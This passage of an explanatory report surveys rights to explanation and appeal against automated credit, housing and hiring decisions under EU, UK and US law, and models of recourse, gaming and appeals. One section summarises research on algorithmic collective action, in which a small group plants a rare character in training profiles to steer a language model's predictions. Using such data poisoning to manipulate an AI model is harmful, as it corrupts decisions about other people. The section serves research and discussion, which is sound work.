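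The Court ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person sees. It also ruled out an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a business secret was at stake. A company can no longer simply reply, as SCHUFA did to OQ, that its weights are secret. But the person still needs an authority or a judge to overcome a secrecy claim. In CK's case, more than five years passed between the Austrian court's finding and the Court's ruling, and the case then went back to a court in Vienna to decide what the company had to do.

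### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act places duties on deployers of "high-risk" systems. Its Annex III lists most of the high-risk systems that judge people, including those used for hiring and dismissal, monitoring at work, exam grading, public benefits, credit scoring, and life and health insurance. It doesn't list tenant screening by private landlords, so a score like SafeRent's would have to qualify as credit scoring to count as high-risk.

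Three articles concern the people judged:

- Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system, even if it only assists with a decision about them.
- Article 27 requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of credit and insurance scoring to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start. The assessment must cover who is likely to suffer harm and how they could complain. It doesn't oblige the deployer to ask them.
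- Article 86 lets a person demand a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 86 of the AI Act reaches further than the GDPR in one important way, because it can apply even when a human made the decision. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that it covers any use of a system's output that is capable of substantially influencing the result. A recruiter who reads an AI-ranked list and then picks the top five would owe an explanation under the AI Act, but might well owe none under Article 22 of the GDPR. However, Article 86 gives no right to a review, so a person who wants to object after getting an explanation has to use some other law.

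She also has to know that an AI system was used. Wendehorst and Dorffner point out that someone who only suspects this has no proof, and so no practical way to use the right. They suggest that where there are objective signs, such as how common AI is in that industry, the deployer should have to give some account of how it reached its decision. That would help, but it is only their proposal for how courts should read the law.

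Another gap is that the Act lets a provider conclude that its Annex III system isn't high-risk, for example because it does only a narrow preparatory task. Wendehorst and Dorffner think that Article 86 then doesn't apply to the system, although a deployer can't make the same argument about its own use of a system that the provider has classed as high-risk.

### Whether the right to explanation was postponed

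All three articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, which lawyers call the AI omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026. The Commission had proposed it in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026). It postponed most high-risk duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the law kept August 2026 as the general starting date for provisions without their own date.

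The official text of the amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act. Section 3 includes Articles 26(11) and 27. The amendment doesn't mention Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. Going by the wording, the right to an explanation in Article 86 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, but the duty in Article 26(11) to tell people about the system has not.

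Hardly anyone can rely on the Article 86 right to an explanation yet, because it covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines what is high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the right's practical reach depends on when the high-risk rules take effect. One could argue that the right applies regardless, because Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which was not postponed.

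A more serious obstacle is Article 111, which the omnibus also amended. If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the high-risk rules start, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Every system now in use predates those rules. A deployer can therefore cite Article 111 against an Article 86 request today, and could still do so in 2029 for an old system that hadn't been significantly redesigned. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. The safest reading is that Article 86's start date didn't formally change, but that people shouldn't rely on the article before December 2027, and perhaps not even then against older private systems. A court might interpret the Act more generously.

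The amended Act expressly does not affect the GDPR, so OQ and CK would have the same rights today against any scoring system, regardless of its age.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The Commission also proposed changing the GDPR in a separate part of the same package. The right not to be subject to automated decisions, which opens Article 22, would be replaced with a list of when organisations may make them. The three permitted grounds would stay the same. More importantly, a lender could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

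At present, an applicant can argue that automation wasn't necessary because the lender has staff who could read her file. The proposal would remove that argument but keep her rights to human intervention and to contest the result. The change would therefore matter most to applicants who want a human to make the initial decision, rather than review an automated one.

ECNL, a civil society group that campaigns for civic freedoms, is more worried in its *AI Omnibus* (2026) about another part of the proposal, which would narrow the definition of personal data to information that the organisation holding it could link to an individual. A company might then claim that its data aren't personal and so carry no data protection rights. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), the member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026. Nothing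 changes until Parliament and the Council agree on one text, so the present Article 22 still applies.

### The United Kingdom after its own rewrite

Britain has already made a larger change through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. These took effect in February 2026. An organisation may now make significant automated decisions on almost any lawful basis, including its own legitimate interests. The old restrictions still apply mainly to sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

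In exchange, the organisation must always give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act also defines an automated decision more helpfully than the EU does, as one with no meaningful human involvement. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the result. Ministers can refine the definition by regulation. A rejected British borrower therefore has roughly the same remedies as a German one, but far weaker grounds for arguing that the decision should not have been automated.

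### American rules on credit and automated decisions

The oldest of these duties applies whether or not a lender uses AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its implementing regulation, a US lender that rejects an application must normally notify the applicant within 30 days and either give the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Failing to reach a qualifying score doesn't count as a specific reason under the regulation, so a lender couldn't just write "your score was 430 and we require 443". It would have to say, for instance, that she had too many overdue accounts, though it wouldn't have to explain why that counted against her.

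For tenants and job applicants, the main statute is the Fair Credit Reporting Act. A landlord who rejects an applicant because of a screening agency's report must tell them so and name the agency. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes, which the agency must usually investigate within 30 days. This works well when the report wrongly lists someone else's debt, but it doesn't help when a scoring formula ignores housing vouchers, because a report can leave them out and still be accurate.

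Both statutes are still in force. In 2022 the federal consumer finance regulator warned lenders that using a complicated model does not excuse vague reasons. Agencies can withdraw such guidance much more easily than Congress can repeal a statute, but the duty to give reasons doesn't depend on it. Neither statute entitles anyone to have a human reconsider the decision.

California will come closer to that on 1 January 2027, when businesses must comply with new rules on automated decision-making technology under the state's privacy law. The rules cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. A business must give notice before it uses such a tool and, if a person asks, explain the tool's logic and the outcome in their case. People can also opt out, unless the business lets them appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision. Narrower exceptions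 to the opt-out can also apply, for example in hiring.

California's rules apply only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business owes none of these rights if the person making the decision knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules also exclude much of the data that federal credit reporting law covers, so they may leave out many tenant scores.

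Colorado's AI Act of 2024, SB 24-205, was broader. It would have required deployers to give the main reasons for an adverse decision in which AI was a substantial factor, let the person correct their data, and offer an appeal with human review where technically feasible. Lawmakers postponed its start from February to June 2026. A newer law, SB 26-189, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's rules.

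| Law | Trigger | Notice | Reasons | Data correction | Human review | Who can enforce | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Solely automated decision with significant effects | Yes | Procedure actually applied and data used | Yes | Yes, on request | Data protection authorities; individuals in court | Decisions with real human involvement; trade secrets after case-by-case balancing |
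| EU AI Act | Use of an Annex III high-risk system | Yes, from December 2027 | System's role and main elements of the decision | No separate right | No individual right | Market surveillance authorities; private claims depend on national law | Older systems without major redesign; systems that providers class as not high-risk |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Yes | Information about the decision | Yes | Yes | Information regulator; individuals in court | Decisions with meaningful human involvement |
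| California rules | Technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making | Yes, before use | Logic and outcome, on request | Yes, under the state privacy law | Often, as an alternative to opting out | State privacy agency and attorney general | Smaller firms; public bodies; much federally regulated credit data |
| US federal credit laws | Credit denial, or rejection based on a consumer report | Yes, afterwards | Specific reasons from lenders; name of the agency from landlords and employers | Yes, through the reporting agency | No | Regulators; individuals can sue lenders for missing reasons | Decisions involving neither credit nor a consumer report |

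### Objections from businesses and advocacy groups

Businesses mostly accept that people should get some explanation. They complain about cost, timing and overlapping rules, and EU lawmakers accepted much of their case. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, reports that telecoms groups wanted the high-risk rules to start a year after technical standards were ready, while a tech industry association asked for fixed dates in December 2027 and August 2028. The final law uses those fixed dates.

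According to the preamble of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the reason for the delay was that standards and national supervisors weren't ready, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. This is a poor reason for postponing Article 26(11), because an employer doesn't need a technical standard to write "we use software to rank applications". It is a fair reason for delaying rules on testing a model's accuracy or documenting its training data, where a provider could spend heavily and then find that the standard required something else.

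The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, or roughly 15 to 45 cents per EU resident. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. The estimate covers only administrative costs, so it leaves out the effect on people who go those 16 months without learning that a system assessed them.

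The complaint about overlap is partly justified, since a bank now has to read the GDPR, the AI Act and consumer credit law together. Article 86 of the AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation, reduces the overlap by applying only where EU law doesn't already provide that right. A bank that gives a proper explanation under the GDPR probably won't have to write a second one.

Advocacy groups object mainly to the ways providers can avoid the rules. ECNL expects providers to rush systems onto the market before December 2027 to benefit from the exemption for older ones. It's too early to know whether they will, but they have a clear incentive, especially for systems that would cost the most to make compliant. Campaigners stopped a proposal that would have let providers declare a system not high-risk without registering it. However, the public register will no longer show the justification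 for that declaration, so a person who finds the system there will learn that she has no right to an explanation under Article 86 without learning why.

ECNL also criticises the weaker duty to train staff. Deployers used to have to ensure that employees understood AI well enough, but now they only have to support their learning about it. This affects human review because an employee who doesn't understand a score is unlikely to overrule it.

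In the United States the argument is more often about who can sue. California leaves enforcement of its automated decision rules to the state, as Colorado's 2024 act did. Businesses prefer this because class actions are expensive and a single agency can develop consistent rules. But an agency has to choose its cases, and a person whose case it doesn't choose can't enforce her rights under those rules. The new rules leave discrimination claims like Louis's in place, but those don't help someone whose only complaint is that nobody explained the decision.

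Still, a right to sue is worth little to someone who would spend more on the lawsuit than they lost from the decision. Wendehorst and Dorffner observe that a claim for damages over a missing explanation requires a loss, and that the loss will mainly be a worse chance of challenging the decision, which is hard to value in money. CK had a private right, a final judgment in her favour and eventually a ruling from the EU's highest court, but few people would have persisted over a phone contract at €10 a month.

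## Mathematical models of explanation, recourse and appeal

In CK's case, the EU Court of Justice suggested that a company might explain a credit decision by saying how different data would have changed it. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation, and they use it mostly to offer recourse, which is advice on what a person could change to get a better decision. Their models show when this advice helps people or backfires, and why it is of little use to someone who thinks the decision was wrong. Simple models also help predict who will appeal, and whether those appeals give the deployer a reason to fix its system.

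### The cheapest change that flips a decision

Let x be the data a lender holds on an applicant, and let f(x) be 1 if its model approves her and 0 if it rejects her. Let c(x, z) be what it would cost her to change her data from x to z. A counterfactual explanation solves the following problem, which *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) states in almost the same form:

minimise c(x, z) over all z for which f(z) = 1

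In other words, it finds the cheapest change that would have got her the loan.

Suppose the lender gives everyone 300 points, adds 4 for each $1,000 of yearly income, subtracts 20 for each overdue account, and approves anyone with at least 450. An applicant who earns $40,000 a year and has three overdue accounts scores 400. Clearing each overdue account would cost her $300, and she values the effort of earning an extra $1,000 a year at $200.

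| Change | New score | Cost to her |
|---|---|---|
| Clear all three accounts | 460 | $900 |
| Clear two accounts and earn $2,500 more | 450 | $1,100 |
| Clear one account and earn $7,500 more | 450 | $1,800 |
| Earn $12,500 more | 450 | $2,500 |

The lender should therefore tell her that it would have approved her if she'd had no overdue accounts. But suppose a neighbour with identical data can easily get extra shifts, so each additional $1,000 of income costs her only $50. Her best option would be to earn $12,500 more. The lender doesn't know either woman's costs, so it has to guess them, often by measuring how much the data would have to change.

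A programmer can rule out impossible advice, such as becoming younger, by giving it a very large penalty. Allowing for changes that affect each other is harder. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, note that counterfactual explanations often ignore causal links between features. For example, if the score also counted savings, an applicant who used hers to clear her accounts might end up no better off.

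### Showing that the decision was wrong

The formula assumes the rejection is correct, so an applicant could get advice to pay off overdue accounts that belong to a stranger with the same name.

Freiesleben and colleagues define contestability separately. Let y be 1 if the applicant would in fact repay, let p(x) be the true probability that someone with her data repays, and let τ be the lowest probability the lender accepts. The lender doesn't know p or y. It has an estimate, p̂, and a record of her data, x̃, which may contain mistakes. This gives three decisions to compare:

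- The normatively correct decision approves her if y = 1.
- The epistemically correct decision approves her if p(x) > τ.
- The actual decision approves her if p̂(x̃) > τ.

She has grounds to contest the actual decision if it differs from either of the other two. Recourse, by contrast, changes x but not the lender's estimate or threshold.

Counterfactuals are weak evidence that a particular decision was wrong. In a German credit dataset, Freiesleben and colleagues found an applicant whom their model rejected for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved for 1,382. Asking for more money shouldn't help, so the model must be wrong about at least one of the two requests, but the mistake could be the approval. They prove that even if the applicant's intuitions about lending are right, counterfactuals and two other popular kinds of explanation can show only that the model makes an error somewhere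 near her case, not that her own rejection was wrong.

They identify three kinds of evidence that can do more. The simplest is a mistake in the applicant's data. If correcting it flips the model's output, the lender has to change the decision or go against its model. Another is evidence about something the model left out, such as Louis's voucher and her 16 years of rent payments. The last is disagreement among models. A lender could usually have trained many other models that perform just as well. If 30% of them would approve the applicant and 70% would reject her, at least 30% are wrong about her, whichever decision is correct.

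This disagreement is a good reason to review the rejection but a weaker reason to reverse it. The 30% is the minimum chance that a randomly chosen model misjudges her, not the chance that this rejection was a mistake. The lender can also reply that most of the models reject her.

Freiesleben and colleagues also offer a proof that, with the best possible models, considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. That is true at a threshold of 50%, where both kinds of mistake count equally, but it can fail for the landlord who rejects anyone with a risk above 9%. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 5% risk. He accepts them all and is wrong about 5. New evidence then shows that 4 of the 5 bad tenants belong to a group of 20, so he rejects that group. If each bad tenant accepted counts as a loss of 10 and each good tenant rejected as a loss of 1, his losses fall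 from 50 to 26. But his wrong decisions rise from 5 to 17, because he rejects 16 good tenants and still accepts 1 bad one. Letting rejected people choose what extra evidence to submit is therefore safer than letting deployers collect more data on everyone.

Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, model a challenge as a formal argument between the person and the institution. The institution starts with a claim and no reason, such as "your loan should be rejected". The applicant disputes it, so the institution has to give a reason, perhaps that she is over 18 and can't have a youth loan. She can then dispute her recorded age or cite a stronger rule, such as an exception for unemployed people under 25. Whoever runs out of strong enough arguments loses. The model allows the objection that a decision is unfair, so an applicant could use it to challenge the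 9% threshold itself. However, somebody has to decide beforehand which kinds of argument count, and if the institution decides, it can exclude objections about fairness.

### Letting people test the system

Huang and Grote argue that the facts useful for recourse rarely overlap with those useful for a challenge. Recourse depends on things a person can change, such as her debts, whereas a challenge often depends on things she can't easily change and the deployer shouldn't consider, such as her race, sex or age. One explanation is therefore unlikely to serve both purposes.

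Giving people every relevant counterfactual quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. A hiring model might still reject a woman of colour if only her race were changed to white or only her gender to male, but accept her if both were changed. Ruling out discrimination therefore requires testing combinations of features as well as each feature alone. With three yes-or-no features there are 7 possible changes to test, and with six there are 63.

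Huang and Grote would let people choose a limited number of queries themselves, with help from a case worker who knows the field. Stewart's proposal for "counterfactual interrogation rights" is more specific. After an adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to a test copy of the model version that judged her. She could submit up to 50 altered versions of her data and see the resulting scores and percentiles, but not the model's internal workings. She would have grounds for appeal if any of these things happened:

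- a change that shouldn't matter moved her from rejection to acceptance, or the reverse;
- it moved her by more than 15 percentile points, or by more than 5 if she was already within 10 points of the cut-off;
- at least three changes formed a pattern typical of discrimination.

In Stewart's invented example, a hiring model gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The deployer would then have to justify the difference.

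The employer could object that 0.71 was the mistake, as the loan request of 1,382 suggests. But if the employer isn't allowed to consider age, the model's dependence on age is the fault, and Maria doesn't need to show which score was right. The tests are therefore much better at exposing discrimination than ordinary inaccuracy. They are also a clumsy way to find clerical errors. Huang and Grote observe that a bank can find these more cheaply by asking people to check their records.

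A limit of fifty queries wouldn't cover all 63 combinations of six features, but a higher limit would make it easier to copy the model or extract private information. A dishonest deployer could also programme the test copy to behave better than the real one. Stewart suggests unannounced audits and penalties like those for cheating on emissions tests.

### Who appeals, and whether the deployer fixes the system

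Even someone with good evidence may not appeal. A simple model assumes that she does so if

chance of success × benefit > cost of appealing

A person decides whether to appeal based on the chance of success she believes she has. Hylton and Kim, in *The Economics of Appeals*, reach a similar conclusion about court cases, where who appeals depends in large part on what litigants believe about their prospects.

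Suppose a deployer denies 1,000 people something worth 1,000 to each of them, and 300 of the denials are wrong. An appeal succeeds with probability 0.8 if the denial was wrong and 0.1 if it was right, and everyone knows their own chance. The burden of appealing is equivalent to losing 100 for half of each group and 900 for the other half, who have less free time, worse English or nobody to help them.

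| Group | People | Expected gain | Cost | Appeals | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly denied, low cost | 150 | 800 | 100 | 150 | 120 |
| Wrongly denied, high cost | 150 | 800 | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| Rightly denied, low cost | 350 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Rightly denied, high cost | 350 | 100 | 900 | 0 | 0 |

So 150 people appeal and 120 win. The overturn rate is 80%, but 180 errors stand, 150 of them in the high-cost half.

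Suppose each reversal costs the deployer 500 in staff time and legal fees, and a repair costing 100,000 would prevent all 300 errors. The 120 reversals cost 60,000, so the repair would cost more than it saves. Without it, the wrongly denied people lose 195,000 in total, with 180,000 in benefits and 15,000 in filing costs. If all 300 appealed, 240 would win, the reversals would cost 120,000, and the repair would save the deployer money. Even at the lower appeal rate, a repair that lasted for two batches of 1,000 decisions would save 120,000 in reversal costs, more than its price. An insurer would have less reason to make the repair, because it would also have to pay the 180 claims it now avoids.

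In this example, a small change in filing cost can change the overturn rate sharply. If the low filing cost fell from 100 to 99, the 350 rightly denied people in the low-cost half would appeal too, and 35 of them would win. The overturn rate would drop from 80% to 31%, although the deployer would correct the same number of errors. A low overturn rate therefore does not prove that a system makes few mistakes.

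Making appeals free isn't necessarily best, because all 1,000 people would then appeal and reviewers would have to find the 300 errors among them. If everyone in the example faced the same cost, anywhere from 100 to just under 800, all the wrongly denied people would appeal and nobody else would. The aim should be to bring the high costs below 800. Cutting them from 900 to 790 would add 150 appeals, but cutting them only to 810 would add none. AI could help lower these costs. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies offer claimants an AI system that explains how to appeal and what further evidence would help, which would matter most to people who can't afford a lawyer.

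Appeals can also be unequal in practice. *Fairness Drift* (2026), a study of algorithmic property valuations, found that appeals and the resulting reductions both rose steeply with a property's value. However, they didn't undo the gains in fairness from a better algorithm.

A deployer could also exploit the differences. In PBS's *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims*, the law professor Jennifer Oliva worries that insurers could use AI to find expensive patients who are unlikely to appeal. She was describing a danger, not a documented practice. If the deployer in the example can identify the 500 low-cost people and checks their files properly for 50 each, it spends 25,000, avoids 60,000 in reversals and receives no appeals, while 150 wrongly denied people get nothing. A regulator who looked only at complaints wouldn't notice this.

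A right of appeal can also change the original decisions, which the model treats as fixed. *School Choice with Appeals* (2026) examines a way of allocating school places in which each school takes the children who ranked it first before considering any others. Families who rank a popular school first and miss out may then lose their second choice too, so they have a reason to hide their true preferences. The prospect of an appeal reduced this problem both in theory and in an experiment, and students ended up substantially better off, though counting successful appeals would miss part of that benefit.

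### Gaming, and who pays to prevent it

Deployers often defend secrecy by saying that people would game a rule they understood. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a two-player game. The deployer publishes a rule, and each person then changes her data if the benefit of acceptance outweighs the burden of the change. The model assumes that both sides know this burden and that changing the data doesn't improve what the data is meant to measure, so the deployer wants to judge people by their original data.

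Their example is a school that uses the number of books in a child's home to predict success. Suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, and a place is worth the price of 40 books to a family. If the school publishes a cut-off of 100, every family with at least 60 books can buy enough to get in. If it sets the cut-off at 140, only families that already own at least 100 will get in, as the school wants, but those with fewer than 140 have to buy more books just to qualify.

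Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can find a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple structure, like the price of extra books. For more complicated costs, even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that, in general, it is hard to find even a rule that no small adjustment would improve. So some deployers who publish their rules may be unable to design them to withstand gaming.

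Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, criticise earlier models for treating the costs of adapting as fixed even though past decisions influence them. For example, once schools count books, somebody may start selling them cheaply by the box. Costs also differ between people, as *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) emphasises. A higher cut-off therefore does the most harm to people who deserve acceptance but find it hardest to adapt.

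The risk of gaming is a stronger reason to hide some kinds of information than others. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* defines gaming as turning a correct rejection into an undeserved acceptance. By that definition, an applicant who pays off real debts and becomes more likely to repay hasn't gamed the system. She also can't game a credit score by learning that it took her race into account, or by seeing the lender's record of her own accounts. People who want to contest a decision therefore mostly need information that is relatively safe to disclose.

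### When recourse leads to more mistakes

Even advice that really improves people's prospects can make decisions less accurate. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) compared error rates with and without recourse. Accuracy can fall because the formula selects the change that takes the least effort, which moves a person only as far as the threshold, where the model is least certain about her.

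Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, and rejects 100 people who each have a 10% chance. The lender is wrong about the 10 who would have repaid. If all 100 follow its advice on how to get approved and raise their chance of repaying to 50%, it approves them all and is wrong about the 50 who don't repay. If the advice changes their data but not their chance of repaying, it still approves them all and is wrong about the 90 who don't repay.

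Fokkema and colleagues prove that recourse always increases errors if the original model is as accurate as possible, both kinds of error count equally, and people move exactly to a 50% threshold. In one of their simulated examples, the error rate rises from 10% to 31% when the improvement is real and to 50% when it isn't. They also tested recourse on real datasets, using a second model to estimate how people would turn out after following the advice. On census data, their neural networks' error rates rose from about 16% to between 25% and 38%, depending on the network and the type of advice. But with one of the three types of advice, the error rates of two tree-based models fell, in one case from 15% to 5%. The researchers suggest this may happen when a model is little better than guessing about the people it rejects, a situation their proofs don't cover.

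The assumption that both errors count equally matters a great deal. If the landlord rejects 100 applicants who each carry a 20% risk, he loses 80 and the good tenants among them lose 720. If advice helps all 100 reduce their risk to 9%, he accepts them and loses about 91 to bad tenants. He is slightly worse off, but the applicants avoid losing 720, so the two sides together gain as long as each applicant loses less than about 7 by making the changes. Wrong decisions also fall from 80 to 9. Loans are a less favourable case, because defaulting hurts the borrower too. Fokkema and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions might differ if deployers and the people they judge had different losses. They still argue that recourse isn't fit for wide use unless it is beneficial nearly all the time, which seems too strict a test.

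They also show that a lender that expects people to follow its advice can raise its threshold so that it approves exactly the people it would have approved without recourse. The people it would have rejected still don't get a loan, and some of those it approves now have to follow the advice first. If the advice produces real improvement, these customers become safer and the lender benefits. If it doesn't, their effort is wasted.

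*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) cautions that giving consumers lists of changes to make may harm them, and suggests auditing a model to check whether the people it rejects could do anything to change the result. Regulators could ask for such an audit, which is less ambitious than requiring personal advice. It would reveal whether a score leaves some people with no way to pass, without anyone having to follow bad advice.

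### Explanations chosen by the deployer

Each of the four changes in the credit example would have got the applicant her loan, so the lender can choose which ones to tell her about without lying. Suppose she would also have got the loan if she had lived in a different neighbourhood. A lender worried about a discrimination claim can tell her only about the overdue accounts.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that this problem can't be solved while the two sides have opposing interests. A bank that has rejected an applicant would rather give her an explanation she can't use against it, whereas engineers debugging their own model want the most informative one. Explanation methods involve many choices, such as which alternatives count as similar to her case, and the bank can make them in ways that outsiders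 can't detect. An examiner can at most check whether the explanation is consistent with the decision. With enough access to the system, the examiner would usually do better to test the decisions directly.

This argument is about incentives and isn't evidence of how often deployers manipulate explanations. But the appeal model suggests how much they could gain by doing so. A wrongly denied person with a filing cost of 100 appeals only if she thinks her chance of winning is above 10%. An explanation that convinced all 150 such people they had no chance would save the deployer the entire 60,000. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* warns about explanations designed to discourage appeals, and notes that human officials can write them too.

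Bordt and colleagues conclude that if society won't allow deployers this discretion, it has to ban opaque models in favour of ones that people can interpret directly. That would help only if the deployer also had to disclose the model. Even with the simple credit formula above, an applicant who sees one counterfactual doesn't know the rest of the formula. Letting her choose the queries, as Stewart and Huang and Grote propose, addresses the problem more directly.

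### Changing what the system learns

In these models, each person acts alone, and her data affects only her own result. But many systems learn from the data of the people they judge, so a group that changes its data together can change the decision rule. Moritz Hardt and co-authors modeled this formally in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023).

In a simplified example, a freelancing platform trains a model on 100,000 profiles to predict workers' skills. A group of 500 workers agree to put the same rare character in their profiles and to list the same skill. Another 200 profiles happen to contain the character but don't list the skill. Of the 700 profiles with the character, 500 list the skill, so a model that predicts the most common answer will predict that anyone who uses the character has the skill. The group controls this prediction with 0.5% of the profiles.

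The group's power depends on how unusual its signal is. If 10% of all other profiles contained the character and none listed the skill, the group would need about 9,100 members. Hardt and his co-authors derived success conditions of this kind for several types of learning algorithm. They tested them by repeatedly training a language model on tens of thousands of résumés from a freelancing platform. The results closely matched the theory, and very small groups often succeeded.

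This leverage has little to do with whether the group deserves a better result, and fake reviewers could use the same technique. A platform that notices the signal can also remove it. Most importantly, the strategy in the example works only if members supply both the data and the answers that the model learns from. Freelancers supply both when they list their own skills, but tenants don't supply the answers, because landlords record who paid the rent. A tenants' association could still coordinate what its members put in their applications, but it would have much less influence over what the scoring model learned from them.

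## Experiments on how people respond to explanations and appeals

A wrongly rejected applicant usually appeals only if she thinks she can win. An explanation might help by showing her what went wrong, or discourage her from appealing by making the rejection sound reasonable. Experiments are a good way to find out which happens, but researchers have mostly used them to measure how fair people find a process. People can find a process fairer without benefiting more from it.

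### Speaking when it is too late

In the classic experiment, which didn't involve algorithms, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990, *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*) gave students a scheduling task and had an experimenter set a target for how much work to do. Some students could give their views before the experimenter set the target, others only once it was final, and a third group not at all. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than the silent group did.

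The students who spoke after the decision felt better treated than those who stayed silent, which psychologists call the voice effect. Neither group had any real influence, so a higher fairness rating doesn't prove that people have gained power over a decision.

If Metropolitan had let Mary Louis talk to a sympathetic employee who had no power over her score, she might have thought better of the company but still not got the apartment. But being listened to may have value in itself, since it suggests that the other side takes you seriously. In that case, the listener should at least be honest about what the conversation can change. The students also cared about more than courtesy, since they preferred to speak while they could still affect the outcome.

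### The first studies of algorithms

Researchers later studied automated decisions with the questionnaires that psychologists had developed for courts and workplaces. An early example is *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018).

Participants in that study read about plausible automated decisions, each with some kind of explanation, and rated how just the decisions were. The researchers deliberately did not consider whether the explanations matched what a real model had done. This was reasonable for a study of reactions, but it means a false explanation could have scored as well as a true one.

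Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, compared explaining an algorithm's decision with letting people change it. In their laboratory study, an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Telling people what standard of fairness the algorithm followed did not by itself make the division seem fairer. Showing them how everyone's preferences had led to the result raised some people's fairness ratings and lowered others'. Letting the group adjust the division consistently made it seem fairer. These participants could change the result, unlike the students who spoke too late. But they were negotiating with one another, whereas a rejected tenant faces a landlord who gains from keeping the rule as it is.

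Being able to appeal may not make people feel better about a decision. In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (2020), Vaccaro and colleagues tested several ways of appealing against automated content moderation. None of them improved people's ratings of the decision's fairness, accountability or trustworthiness, or their sense of control, compared with having no appeal. As the title suggests, people may expect little from an appeal to a company they already distrust. Many participants also questioned the purpose of the moderation or the use of automation at all, and an ordinary appeal form has no place for either complaint.

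In *What's the Appeal?*, Lyons and colleagues (2022) asked participants to choose between review processes that differed in who did the review, how it worked and how long it took. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. One reason was that they thought such a process was the most likely to produce a favourable result. This complicates the voice effect by suggesting that people value being heard partly because they expect it to help their case. The study couldn't show whether they were right.

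### A rejected loan in 24 versions

The most detailed experiment on explanations and appeals together is by Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They recruited people online and analysed answers from 267 of them. Everyone read about Kim, a fictional bank customer whose loan application had failed. The researchers randomly varied four things:

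- whether Kim got an explanation, which gave the weight of each factor and the changes that would have led to approval;
- whether a bank employee checked decisions when the system's confidence was low;
- whether Kim had no appeal, could object and send new information to the same decision-maker, or could have a different human decide again using the original information;
- whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

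About 11 participants read each of the 24 versions, then rated informational fairness (whether the bank had told Kim enough) and procedural fairness (whether the process was fair).

Explanations had a large effect on ratings of informational fairness, with a partial eta squared of 0.22. This statistic is roughly the share of variation in ratings that one factor explains after setting aside the other factors, and researchers conventionally call 0.14 large. The option to appeal had an effect of 0.14 on ratings of procedural fairness. Human oversight had no detectable effect, and the purpose of the loan didn't change any of these results.

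These effects are large partly because some questions asked directly about what the explanation or appeal provided. Some participants read the bank's reasons and then rated how thorough its information was, so higher scores are to be expected. One of the seven questions about procedural fairness asked whether Kim could get the decision corrected, and the appeal had by far its strongest effect on that question, at 0.46. Yurrita and colleagues call this result "somewhat unsurprising".

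In two of the other questions, which are more revealing, participants rated from −3 to 3 how much voice Kim had in the process and how much influence Kim had over the result.

| Appeal available to Kim | Voice | Influence over the result |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Objections and new information, same decision-maker | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| New human decision-maker, original information | −0.65 | −1.30 |

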